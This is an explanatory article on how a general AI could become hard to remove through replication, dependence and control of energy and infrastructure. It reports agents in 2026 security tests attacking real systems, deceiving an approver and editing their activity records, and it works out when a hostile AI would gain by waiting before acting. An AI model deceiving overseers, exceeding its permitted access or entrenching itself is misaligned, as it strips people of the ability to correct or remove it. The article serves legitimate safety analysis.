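# How a general AI could gradually become hard to remove: copying, dependence and control of energy, food and infrastructure

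## The argument step by step

A general AI is an AI system that can do most kinds of intellectual work, rather than one narrow task such as reading X-rays. Such a system could gradually become hard to remove as it runs in more and more copies, its users come to rely on it, and it gains control of the energy, food and infrastructure that people need. This could happen without the sudden events that people worried about losing control of AI often describe, such as the AI escaping, deceiving its makers or taking over weapons. Switching the AI off may remain physically possible throughout, but doing so would cause more and more harm, until people were no longer willing to do it.

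Removal here means ending an AI's operation and influence, in one organisation or everywhere it runs. Removal cost is everything people lose by removing it: interrupted services, lost benefits, and the time and money needed to replace the AI.

### Weights, instances and agents

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called its weights. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Each running copy is an instance, and many instances of one model can work on unrelated jobs at the same time. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software, accounts and other tools. For example, an agent could handle a customer's complaint by reading it, finding the order, paying the refund and closing the case, rather than only drafting a reply. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda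 with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, companies deployed far more agents in 2025 than before and gave them more autonomy, and both trends continued in early 2026.

Human workers cannot be copied, so a utility that wants a second grid engineer must wait years for another person to be trained. A person can also do only one task at a time, and *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) contrasts this limit with the cheap replication of AI agents. According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), AI labour can work without fatigue and in many places at once, and it can be replicated almost instantly.

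Copies still cost money to run. The economic model in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) separates the fixed cost of training, which all deployments share, from the costs that each deployment adds. In simplified form, if training costs F and each of n instances costs c to run, the average cost per instance is F/n + c. As n grows, F/n shrinks towards zero, but c stays the same. Since c covers chips and electricity, a large population of instances needs a large supply of both, which somebody has to maintain.

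Who holds an AI's weights matters more for removing it than how many copies exist. A company that keeps its weights private and runs every instance in its own data centres can stop a million instances by withdrawing one service. It cannot do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights. A developer can publish private weights later but cannot take published ones back, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk. Copies could also multiply through autonomous replication, in which an AI sets up running copies of itself on other machines without human help.

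### The five premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. The AI comes to run in many copies.
2. People and institutions come to need it.
3. It gains a hold on energy, food and other infrastructure.
4. Removal cost rises with each of these steps.
5. At some point, people who want the AI gone no longer remove it.

The wording of premise 5 matters because the argument concerns people who have a reason to remove the AI, such as evidence that it is doing harm, but leave it running because of what they would lose. If an AI serves everyone well and nobody wants it gone, its survival is easy to explain and may not be a problem.

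Premise 3 also needs a definition of "hold", because almost any software in a power company could count as one. The clearest case is write access, which is permission to change a system or give it commands, not just read its data. Advice can have much the same effect when operators follow it without checking.

An AI with aims of its own could push every one of these steps along. None of them strictly requires one.

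| Premise | How people alone could bring it about | What an AI with aims could add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Many copies | Companies start instances for customers; others download open weights | Autonomous replication |
| 2. Need | Users abandon slower or dearer methods | Making itself useful where a replacement is hardest to find |
| 3. Hold on infrastructure | Operators grant write access to save time or money | Seeking access that its tasks do not require |
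| 4. Rising removal cost | Organisations let old skills and equipment go | Discouraging people from keeping alternatives |
| 5. No removal | People judge the loss too great, or wait for others to act first | Persuasion, bargaining or threats |

An AI can have aims in this sense without hatred or consciousness. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) compares two options for a system that scores outcomes by some criterion: continuing to operate, or accepting interruption. If V is the expected score, the criterion favours continuing whenever V(continue) > V(stop). A delivery-planning system might meet this condition simply because it plans no deliveries while switched off. The condition can fail if the task is complete, another system can take over, or the criterion gives weight to authorised interruption. Even when the condition holds, it gives the system only a motive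 to resist, and the system would also need an available action that affects whether people can stop it.

An AI's aims therefore matter most when people resist the process. If managers are handing influence to AI only because it is convenient, a rule that makes this inconvenient should slow the transfer. But an AI that wanted the influence might look for a way around the rule.

The argument depends heavily on premise 4. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that turning computers off, the usual reply to worries about AI, often works. They argue that it works when people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components within their reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Many scattered copies make the activity harder to trace, while dependence on the AI and its hold on infrastructure make interrupting it more hazardous. A gradual process also makes it harder to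 act in time, because the AI is easiest to remove while it is new, when people have the least evidence that they should remove it.

Removing the AI need not become harder, however. An organisation can hand over a great deal of work and still take it back if it maintains a fallback, which is a tested way to keep a service running without the AI. Fallbacks cost money every year and bring no return until someone needs them. That makes them an obvious target for savings, but people can choose to keep them.

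Each premise needs its own evidence, and how much of the argument remains depends on which premise fails. If the AI never spreads and runs in a single building, the switch is easy to find, but using it still harms the hospitals that rely on that building, so a weaker version of the argument holds. If the AI spreads everywhere but nobody comes to need it, it resembles a computer worm. It is hard to eradicate, but removing copies does little harm because nobody relies on them.

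An AI that people need only for office work is an intermediate case. Removing it would mean losing money and convenience, and societies have put up with large losses of both. The argument is strongest for electricity, water and food, where an interruption of days can kill people. Even if an AI controls these systems, people could bear the losses from removing it if they had working fallbacks. They would also remove it if they proved willing to accept terrible losses, as they have in wars.

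### Use, dependence and control

Being widely used, being hard to replace and being in control are separate conditions, and each has its own test. Discussions of AI's growing influence often treat them as one.

The number of people and organisations that run the AI measures its use. Dependence is measured by what fails when the AI stops, how soon it fails, and what can take over. Control is measured by whose choice takes effect when the AI's output conflicts with what the responsible people want, and whether that choice can be enforced.

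A system can be widely used without people depending on it, and people can depend on a system that controls nothing directly. A translation program may have hundreds of millions of users who could switch to a competitor in an afternoon. A scheduling program may have only one user, a regional grid operator that would struggle for months without it, even though staff approve every schedule and regularly overrule the program. An agent that can send commands to a pump controls that pump until someone intervenes, even if a timer could do the same job. The number of users alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a system would be to remove.

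Dependence can still weaken control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may keep its legal authority over an AI and physical access to it, yet become less and less able to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Staff who approve every schedule for a power grid have control only if they could reject one and run the grid another way. Once nobody remembers how, their approval becomes a formality, even though no rule has changed. An AI may also have more power than its formal permissions suggest, because it has technical access that nobody meant to give it or can sway the person who holds the right to decide.

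Control by an AI also differs from control by its owner. When thousands of firms depend on one company's model, that company gains leverage over them, even if the model is entirely obedient. This is a serious matter for competition law and politics, but it does not make the AI hard for its owner to remove.

### Butler, Forster and Joy

The idea that people might slide into dependence on machines is much older than computers. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. He described machines as a new kingdom of life that was gaining ground "day by day" as more people spent their working lives tending it. He proposed destroying every machine at once. He wrote that if anyone called this impossible, that would prove "the mischief is already done". It is hard to tell how seriously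 he meant this, but the letter contains an early version of premise 5, in which failure to remove the machines is the sign that they have become entrenched.

Butler also saw the main difficulty with the idea, which was that machines relied on people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. His letter therefore describes people and machines as dependent on each other. He expected machines to treat people kindly for that reason, much as people treat horses.

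Butler recalled in a preface to *Erewhon* (1872) that the letter was the first part of the novel he wrote. In the novel, the Erewhonians have destroyed all machinery invented in the previous 271 years after reading a learned treatise on its dangers. The treatise is more cautious than the letter because it considers the harm that removing machines would do. Its author estimates that people stripped of every tool, and of the knowledge to make more, would die out within six weeks, and so recommends destroying only the machines they can spare.

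History provides a partial test of Butler's fear. Industrial societies never gave up machinery and could not have fed themselves without it, yet they scrapped their steam locomotives once diesel and electric ones were better. A society can depend on a kind of technology and still discard any one example of it. The same may be true of AI, where the easiest replacement for one model is often another. But replacing a faulty model helps only if the new one doesn't have the same fault.

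E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops* added the loss of understanding and of fallbacks. Its characters live underground in single rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies air, food and conversation. Each person knows a small part of the system, but nobody understands the whole. The authorities abolish respirators, the only equipment that lets people breathe on the surface, and hardly anyone objects because few want to go there. When the music and the bathwater deteriorate, people complain and then get used to it. Eventually the committee in charge of the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, admits that the apparatus itself needs mending. The air and light fail soon afterwards, and the people in the city die.

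No one in Forster's story plans this outcome. The governing committee announces each change under a pressure whose origin nobody knows. But the ending only partly fits the modern argument. The people who depend on the Machine cannot give it up, yet it cannot last because they have forgotten how to maintain it. Extreme dependence could therefore end in collapse rather than a lasting AI.

Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, added copying, which both earlier writers' arguments lacked. Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, singled out self-replication as the feature that set robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology apart from earlier dangers. He wrote that a bomb explodes once, "but one bot can become many".

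The essay is also well known for a passage on dependence by Theodore Kaczynski, the murderer known as the Unabomber, which Joy found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage describes people letting machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until the decisions become too complex for humans and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Kaczynski expected humanity to drift into this dependence, and ruled out both people deliberately handing over power and machines deliberately seizing it. Joy condemned Kaczynski but thought his reasoning deserved an answer.

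Joy's essay treats copying and dependence as separate dangers. His worst case was a plague of tiny machines, which nobody would rely on or hesitate to destroy. He considered runaway copying on computer networks a lesser problem that could, at worst, disable a machine or bring down a network. The present argument connects the two dangers through premise 3. Once pumps, substations and food distribution take commands over a network, software that spreads on that network can reach the physical systems that people need.

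### Three views

People who seriously debate this argument hold three main views. The first is that an AI would gather influence slowly and on purpose, because influence helps it reach its goals. The second, often called gradual disempowerment, is that influence would pass to AI systems through many separate human decisions, without any AI seeking it. The third is that AI will stay removable, because it needs people to keep it running and because people will resist. These views differ largely on questions of fact, such as whether an AI can copy itself and keep running outside its owner's control, whether depending on an AI stops people from removing it, how much infrastructure AI controls, and whether authorities could shut down an AI that had already spread.

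## The view that an AI would gather influence slowly and on purpose

People who hold this view think a future AI could have goals beyond its assigned work and could recognise that influence over people, money and machines would help it achieve them. It would have no reason to start a fight it might lose. Instead, it could follow a strategy called deliberate accumulation, making itself useful, gaining access and avoiding alarm until removing it would cause greater losses than people would accept.

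### Why influence helps with almost any goal

The view rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals may share many instrumental ones. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. People with different ambitions, for example, all find money useful. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a capable chess-playing machine, built without special precautions, would resist being switched off and would try to acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged and acquiring resources among the goals that most agents would share.

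In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give instrumental convergence as their main reason for expecting AI agents to preserve themselves. They count control over the agent's surroundings, which include people, as another instrumental goal. They also describe ways self-preservation could arise without instrumental convergence. Some developers might build in self-preservation because they would welcome AI replacing humanity, and others because they want a more human-like companion.

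Reinforcement learning could also lead an AI to seek influence. In this method, a scoring process rewards an AI's behaviour, and training strengthens whatever scores well. An AI that took over the scoring process could give itself the highest reward indefinitely, but only as long as people could not take it back. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 theoretical result that the best strategy for maximising reward is to tamper with it and preserve oneself, where both are feasible.

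These arguments show that influence would be useful to an AI, but not that an AI will seek it. To seek it, the AI must plan far enough ahead to benefit from the influence, notice that it is available, and expect to gain more than it risks. An agent whose goal ends when it resolves a customer's complaint has no use for influence it would hold next year. Bengio and colleagues list a short planning horizon among the ways to make agents safer. An AI would therefore accumulate influence deliberately only if it had open-ended goals that extend over years. Developers may move towards such systems because customers want agents that can run long projects without supervision.

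### How an AI could make itself hard to remove

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, argues that savvy agents would embed themselves in essential functions, so that people could not switch them off without harming themselves. Such an agent would deliberately make itself harder to remove. It would prefer running a hospital's supply chain to an equally interesting job writing advertisements, because the hospital would have more trouble removing it.

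Hendrycks's paper takes its title from a second argument, which does not depend on any AI planning to gain influence. Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet these conditions because developers build many variants, base new ones on old ones and copy those that succeed. If organisations keep the systems they find hard to drop and discard the rest, hard-to-drop systems will become more common.

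Developers and customers decide which AI systems to copy, so the spread of these systems may resemble breeding more than natural selection, and breeders have often chosen docile animals. A company that fears dependence on a supplier can also refuse to buy a system it could not replace. But Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries already favours more autonomous, and therefore more dangerous, AI systems.

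Bengio and colleagues expect that a self-preserving AI would ultimately try to stop depending on human labour to maintain its hardware, because people who can switch it off remain a threat. Until then, it could increase its power by covertly influencing leaders and public opinion, paying people or companies to carry out tasks, or breaking into critical infrastructure. If it were weaker than its human overseers, it would have reason to hide its goals and behave as though it shared theirs.

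Bengio and colleagues accept that people and such an AI might reach a mutually beneficial arrangement, but they expect it to last only until the AI could win a conflict. They compare it to peace between two countries that can destroy each other, which is stable while neither can attack safely. If this is right, years of good behaviour by an AI that still needs people would be weak evidence of how it would act once it no longer needed them.

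The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, describes the longest period of good behaviour. He argues that decades of delay might matter little to an advanced AI that already has hostile intentions, because software does not age. It could embed itself in telecommunications, energy grids, finance, health care and supply chains, where people would welcome it for its convenience and efficiency. It could then gradually shift policy advice and the allocation of resources. By the time it was ready to dominate openly, people would have lost the ability to resist.

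An AI that embedded itself this way would attract less attention than one that broke into infrastructure or bribed officials, because it would mostly be doing work that people had asked it to do. This also makes Yampolskiy's scenario hard to test, since a hostile AI that waits for decades would behave like a harmless one during that time. However, the scenario assumes that waiting is the AI's best strategy, and that assumption can be tested with simple arithmetic.

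### Would an AI wait?

Suppose an AI has goals that its developer would reject, and has some chance of making its position permanent by acting against people now. Call this chance p0. If it waits a year, it will be better placed and the chance will rise to p1. During that year, however, there is a probability r that the developer will replace it with another model, and a retired model can do nothing. Its chance of success if it waits is therefore p1(1 − r), and waiting pays only if

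p1(1 − r) > p0.

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of success if it acts now (p0) and a 15% chance if it waits a year and is not replaced (p1). If the chance that the developer replaces it during the year (r) is 20%, waiting succeeds 12% of the time and is the better choice. If r is 50%, waiting succeeds only 7.5% of the time, and the AI does better by acting at once. The two options are equal when r = 1 − p0/p1, which here is one third.

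The table below uses the same values of p0 and p1. Its last column gives the chance that the AI would still be in service after twenty years, (1 − r)²⁰, if the annual chance of replacement, r, stayed the same.

| Annual chance of replacement (r) | Chance of success after waiting a year | Better choice | Chance of lasting twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.25% | Wait | About 1 in 3 |
| 20% | 12% | Wait | About 1 in 87 |
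| 40% | 9% | Act now | About 1 in 27,000 |
| 60% | 6% | Act now | About 1 in 91 million |

Yampolskiy is right that software does not age, but developers retire it. Even at a 20% annual chance of replacement, few models would survive long enough to carry out a plan lasting decades. Actual turnover looks fast. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes developers releasing leading models every few months. Anthropic was testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and had reached Claude Opus 5 by September.

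A new release does not always end the use of an old model, so r is lower than the pace of releases suggests. A utility that has spent a year certifying one version may keep using it long after the developer has released newer ones. An AI that could copy itself to machines outside its developer's control might also outlast its official retirement. Still, the arithmetic supports the same conclusion as Bengio and colleagues, who write that a self-preserving AI that knew a new version would replace it might feel pressure to act even if it was unsure of success.

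Waiting can be the better choice even when turnover is fast. An AI that is too weak to achieve anything today loses almost nothing by waiting. If its chance of success is 0.1% now and would be 5% next year, waiting is better even if there is a 90% chance that the developer will replace it first, because a 10% chance of still being in use multiplied by a 5% chance of success is 0.5%. The formula also treats a failed attempt as no worse than quiet retirement. If failure would lead the developer to find and remove the same goals in related models, an AI that cared about those goals would have another reason to wait.

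The choice also depends on how much the AI values the future. If it values success a year from now at 80% of success today, the 12% in the example is worth 9.6%, and acting now becomes better. But an AI that gives little weight to the future also has little reason to want lasting influence.

Holders of the view can reasonably reply that an AI gathering influence would also be lowering r, its annual chance of being replaced, which could give it time to gather more. If a hospital system came to depend on it, r might fall from 50% to 25%. Waiting would then have an 11.25% chance of success, compared with 10% for acting now.

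How well this works depends on what people rely on. A hospital that cannot do without an AI service may be willing to let the supplier replace the underlying model, and may even demand the upgrade. In that case, the hospital's dependence protects the service and the supplier's income, but not the old model. The old model would be safer if the hospital relied on something a successor could not easily reproduce, such as its detailed memory of how the hospital works.

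Replacement might also matter less to an AI than the formula implies, because the AI may expect its successor to share its goals. Bostrom observed that software can easily be copied, so preserving its goals may matter more to it than the survival of any particular copy. If q is the chance that the successor has the same goals and inherits the same opportunity, waiting succeeds with probability p1(1 − r + rq). With a 50% chance of replacement and q at 80%, this comes to 13.5%, so the AI should wait after all. In this example, it should wait whenever q is above one third.

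An AI might have grounds to expect its successor to share its goals if its developer reuses much of the same data and many of the same training methods. It would be wrong to expect this if the developer had noticed a fault and changed the training to remove it. Whether a successor with the same goal would serve the old model's purposes also depends on the goal. A successor could carry on a project to build as many solar farms as possible, but if the old model's goal was its own survival, a successor with the same drive would be a rival. An AI that helps to train its successor could try to pass its goals on, so developers have good reason to check that work closely.

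Together, these calculations make it unlikely that models that developers replace every year or two would wait undetected for decades. If such models had hostile long-term goals and a real chance of success, some would probably act early, and people would see failed attempts while AI was still fairly easy to remove. Waiting would make more sense for a model that runs unchanged in a power station for fifteen years, or for a series of models that reliably inherit the same goals.

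### Motive in the 2026 incidents

In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that AI agents had acted against real outside systems during security tests. In such tests, an agent must find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. Testers often switch off the safeguards that protect released models to measure what the agents can do.

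Anthropic examined four incidents involving four Claude models and seven test runs. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave them access. Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was that the models attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reported at the time that the models seemed to have stayed focused on their assigned tests and had not pursued goals of their own.

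By September, Anthropic had changed its mind about what the models believed. Its researchers reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, behaved much the same when the researchers gave it clearer evidence that the environment was real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Other instances of Mythos 5 that saw the same information without its context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

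Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence to justify continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases, although it examined the fourth less thoroughly. It also searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as severe.

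Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was included in the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped when it realised that it had reached a real system, but this may have been luck, since it carried on in most of the reruns. In some cases the models tried to end the task, which is hard to reconcile with a general drive to keep operating.

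Anthropic's finding about concealment does not extend to the UK case. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one security challenge, 10 of which included unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) traces those 17 to nine of the model's 43 runs. In the most serious run, the agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the person responsible for approving it. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI regarded the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task.

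Outside investigators drew a similar conclusion about motive from a larger incident, in which about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated program would score their test, and some also worked on altering the records of their activity.

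These incidents contain small examples of instrumental convergence. Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a service it needed to continue. In the UK tests, one agent left accounts and materials behind, and later agents working on the same challenge found and used them. Some of the OpenAI agents risked failing their own tests to gain information for the group. Resources, access and cooperation were all useful for a narrow task, as we would expect from Omohundro's argument. The investigators did not find any agent gathering these things for a purpose beyond the test.

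The agents' behavior also fit poorly with a patient strategy. An AI that planned to gain people's trust over many years would have had good reason to behave well in a security test, yet these agents took conspicuous risks to get a test result. The incidents are therefore better evidence of recklessness than of a deliberate effort to gather influence. They are weak evidence against such an effort by other models, because a patient AI would have avoided such incidents. The four incidents that Anthropic examined also came from runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, which gave little opportunity to observe goals that take years to achieve.

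Asking the models about their motives would not settle the matter. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the most serious UK run in a simulation and stopped it just before the attack. They then edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the test. With enough of these edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But when the researchers let it continue the task with all 16 edits, it attacked in every sample. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

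Six of the seven models in the experiment frequently attacked under conditions in which they said, when asked, that attacking would hurt real people. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. This would explain the gap between what the models said and what they did without any hidden goal. The gap also means that an AI's statements about its interest in power, whether assurances that it has none or dramatic confessions that it does, are weak evidence about how it will act.

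Anthropic's later tests suggest that an AI would be taking a risk if it relied on its successors to continue its plans, because models' tendencies can change considerably within months. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently in the real world.

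### How to recognise an AI that seeks influence

An agent that asks for more access may need it for its task. If its job is to fix a shortage of hospital supplies, it cannot do much without the ordering system. To show that an AI was seeking influence for its own sake, or for a goal nobody had given it, investigators would need to find behaviour that its assigned task did not explain.

One test would be to give an agent a task that it can complete with the access it already has, while leaving further access within reach. If the agent repeatedly took the extra access and tried to keep it after finishing, its behavior would be hard to explain as mere thoroughness. The evidence would be stronger if this happened across unrelated tasks, and stronger still if the agent accepted worse results in exchange for influence. For example, an AI that plans a power grid's operations might recommend closing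 the manual control room even though it had calculated that this would cause more blackouts.

Bengio and colleagues mention a more direct experiment, in which developers convince an AI that it is about to be replaced and watch whether it tries to escape. They warn that this requires extreme care and an isolated environment. Based on the calculation about waiting, the experiment could be more informative if developers varied what they told the AI about when it would be replaced and what goals its successor would have. An AI with long-term goals should be more likely to try to escape when it expects to be replaced early, and less likely when it expects its successor to share its goals. An AI that is only careless in pursuing its current task should not respond to information about its successor.

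But models may realise that such an experiment is a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of their reconstruction of the UK incident because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. A model might also try to escape because its training data includes many stories of AIs escaping. Evidence from ordinary use would avoid some of these problems. The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of misbehaviour by agents and to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious cases.

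Even good records might not reveal that an AI was seeking influence if it did so only by doing excellent work and accepting every responsibility people offered. It would not take access it didn't need or do its tasks less well to gain influence. Its record would look the same as that of an AI with no long-term goals whose users had kept giving it more to do.

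## The view that influence would pass to AI without any AI seeking it

An AI with no long-term goals could still become hard to remove if people kept handing it work until they could not manage without it. In this process, called drift, each decision to hand over work may make sense to the person making it, and every AI involved may do exactly what its user asks.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that even slow improvements in AI, without any coordinated attempt to gain power, create a substantial risk that humanity will permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state.

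### Why institutions serve people

People control institutions partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible kind of control matters as much: economies, states and cultures need people in order to function, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, skilled and cooperative. If AI can do what people do, that need disappears.

Companies pay people because they need labour, and people spend their wages on things they want. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink as a share of all income, and ordinary shoppers have less say over what companies produce. More of the economy would then serve other companies, governments and the owners of AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect competitors to displace firms that keep their human staff on principle.

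People could lose influence before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI. Teams that work faster could drive out people who work alone, even if the teams' output reflects human values less well.

Culture depends on people to create ideas and pass them on. An idea that badly harms the people who hold it tends to run out of people to spread it, which roughly limits how harmful a culture can become. That limit weakens once AI systems write much of what people read, choose what they see and keep them company.

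States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which gives citizens something to withhold. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil. Norway is a partial counterexample. It remained a democracy after finding oil, but it was already one and still taxes its citizens' incomes, so it does not show what happens when a state stops needing their work.

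Governments could give everyone a basic income to replace lost wages. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that citizens with no other way to get ahead might then become something like full-time activists, each group pressing the government for a larger payment. Their income would last only as long as the government chose to provide it.

### Why people might not correct the course

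People who lose influence in one area normally use their influence in another to win it back. Workers who lose bargaining power, for example, can vote for a government that protects their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this remedy would weaken as AI spread, because companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion. The resulting policies would let them replace more workers, which would give them more money to spend on influence.

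This argument depends on people losing influence to AI faster than they can rebuild it, which simple arithmetic can illustrate. Suppose people's influence over the economy and over the state are each measured on a scale from 0 to 100, and each falls by 4 points a year because of AI. People use their influence over one to rebuild their influence over the other, and each year they regain points equal to 5% of what they still have. At 100, they can regain 5 points, more than they lose. At 80, they regain exactly what they lose. Below 80, their influence shrinks every year, though slowly at first. Starting from 70, they lose only half a point in the first year and take about 43 years to reach zero.

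If people instead fight harder the more they have lost, and each year regain 10% of what is missing, their influence settles at 60. So the argument for drift works only if people's ability to push back shrinks along with their influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will advance without interruption.

Sienicki and Sienicki count people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it, so a low score alone would not make the loss permanent. People in that condition could still be rich and numerous and hold every formal office.

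### Measurable goals and fragile societies

*What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) describes related dangers in two parts, only one of which includes AI systems that seek influence.

Christiano begins the first part by observing that machine learning works best on goals people can measure quickly. A police force can measure the number of complaints it receives more easily than the amount of crime it prevents. As AI systems get better at reducing complaints, they might eventually do it by hiding failures and discouraging people from complaining. For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the systems become too complex for people to correct unaided, so people use more AI to correct them, and that AI also pursues something measurable. Christiano expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really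 would be getting richer for a time.

In the second part, training produces some AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and an AI that sought influence would perform well in order to get it. Christiano did not know how often this would happen. At first, these systems would be useful and look harmless while deliberately accumulating influence. Once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, these AIs would gain more from the breakdown than from cooperating.

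Christiano's two parts can therefore happen in the same world. People could come to depend on AI through ordinary decisions, and an AI that sought influence could later exploit that dependence. Evidence that influence is drifting to AI does not rule out an AI deliberately accumulating it, and the drift may make deliberate accumulation more dangerous.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by one extremely capable AI. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions from different AI systems weaken society's ability to recover, until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

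Her example is set in 2040. Years of AI-generated propaganda, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and job losses have left people distrustful and economies unstable. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash. People no longer believe official information, and they riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

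This ending is closer to Forster's *The Machine Stops* than to a lasting transfer of influence. The AI systems in Kasirzadeh's example do not become entrenched, and many of them presumably stop working along with everything else. Her argument is still relevant to removing AI, because suddenly shutting down AI that such a fragile society relied on could itself trigger its collapse.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread worldwide, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years.

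### How a power company could lose its fallback

An invented example shows how influence could drift to AI in one organisation. A regional power company employs twelve people who forecast electricity demand and decide which generators to run. Over several years, its managers make four decisions.

| Decision | Reason | What going back would take | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI to forecast demand | Its errors are smaller | Days, because staff still make their own forecasts | Managers |
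| Let AI schedule the generators, with staff approving each schedule | It saves fuel | Weeks, because staff did this work recently | Managers or the regulator |
| Cut the team from twelve to four | Staff rarely change a schedule | A year or more, to hire and train people | Managers, the regulator or a trade union |
| Stop training newcomers and scrap the old software | Nobody uses either | Several years, to rebuild the software and find people who can teach | The regulator or the government, perhaps for the whole industry |

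Going back becomes expensive at the third decision, when the company gives up the team. The AI has not become more capable or gained any new access at that point, and the company could have kept both the AI and the team. A regulator that watched only the technology would therefore miss the change that mattered most.

The managers could have sound financial reasons to cut the team. Suppose the eight extra staff, with their training and software, cost $2 million a year. The managers estimate a 2% chance each year that the company will have to run without the AI, and expect it to lose $50 million if it has no fallback. The expected loss is $1 million a year, so cutting the team saves money. But the blackouts would also cost homes and businesses $400 million, which adds $8 million a year to the expected loss. The fallback is therefore worth $9 million a year, of which the company gets only $1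 million.

Other companies' decisions make the problem worse. The managers may assume they could borrow experienced staff from a neighbouring company in an emergency, which is sensible until the neighbours cut their own teams on the same assumption. Students who see the cuts may choose other careers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar effect, in which organisations stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to take over the work. The skills can then become scarce before AI is good enough to replace them.

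Afterwards it would be hard to say who was to blame. Grey and Segerie note in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that risks of this kind do not require any single AI to behave badly, and that responsibility is spread across many people and organisations. How fast staff lose such skills and how much real utilities already leave to AI are separate factual questions.

A country whose power companies had all gone this far could still reverse course by paying for several years of training. Christiano described a harder case in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). If people had delegated work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they would, like the power company, have no other way to get it done, but the AI systems could also stop them from taking it back.

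### Would aligning each AI with its user solve the problem?

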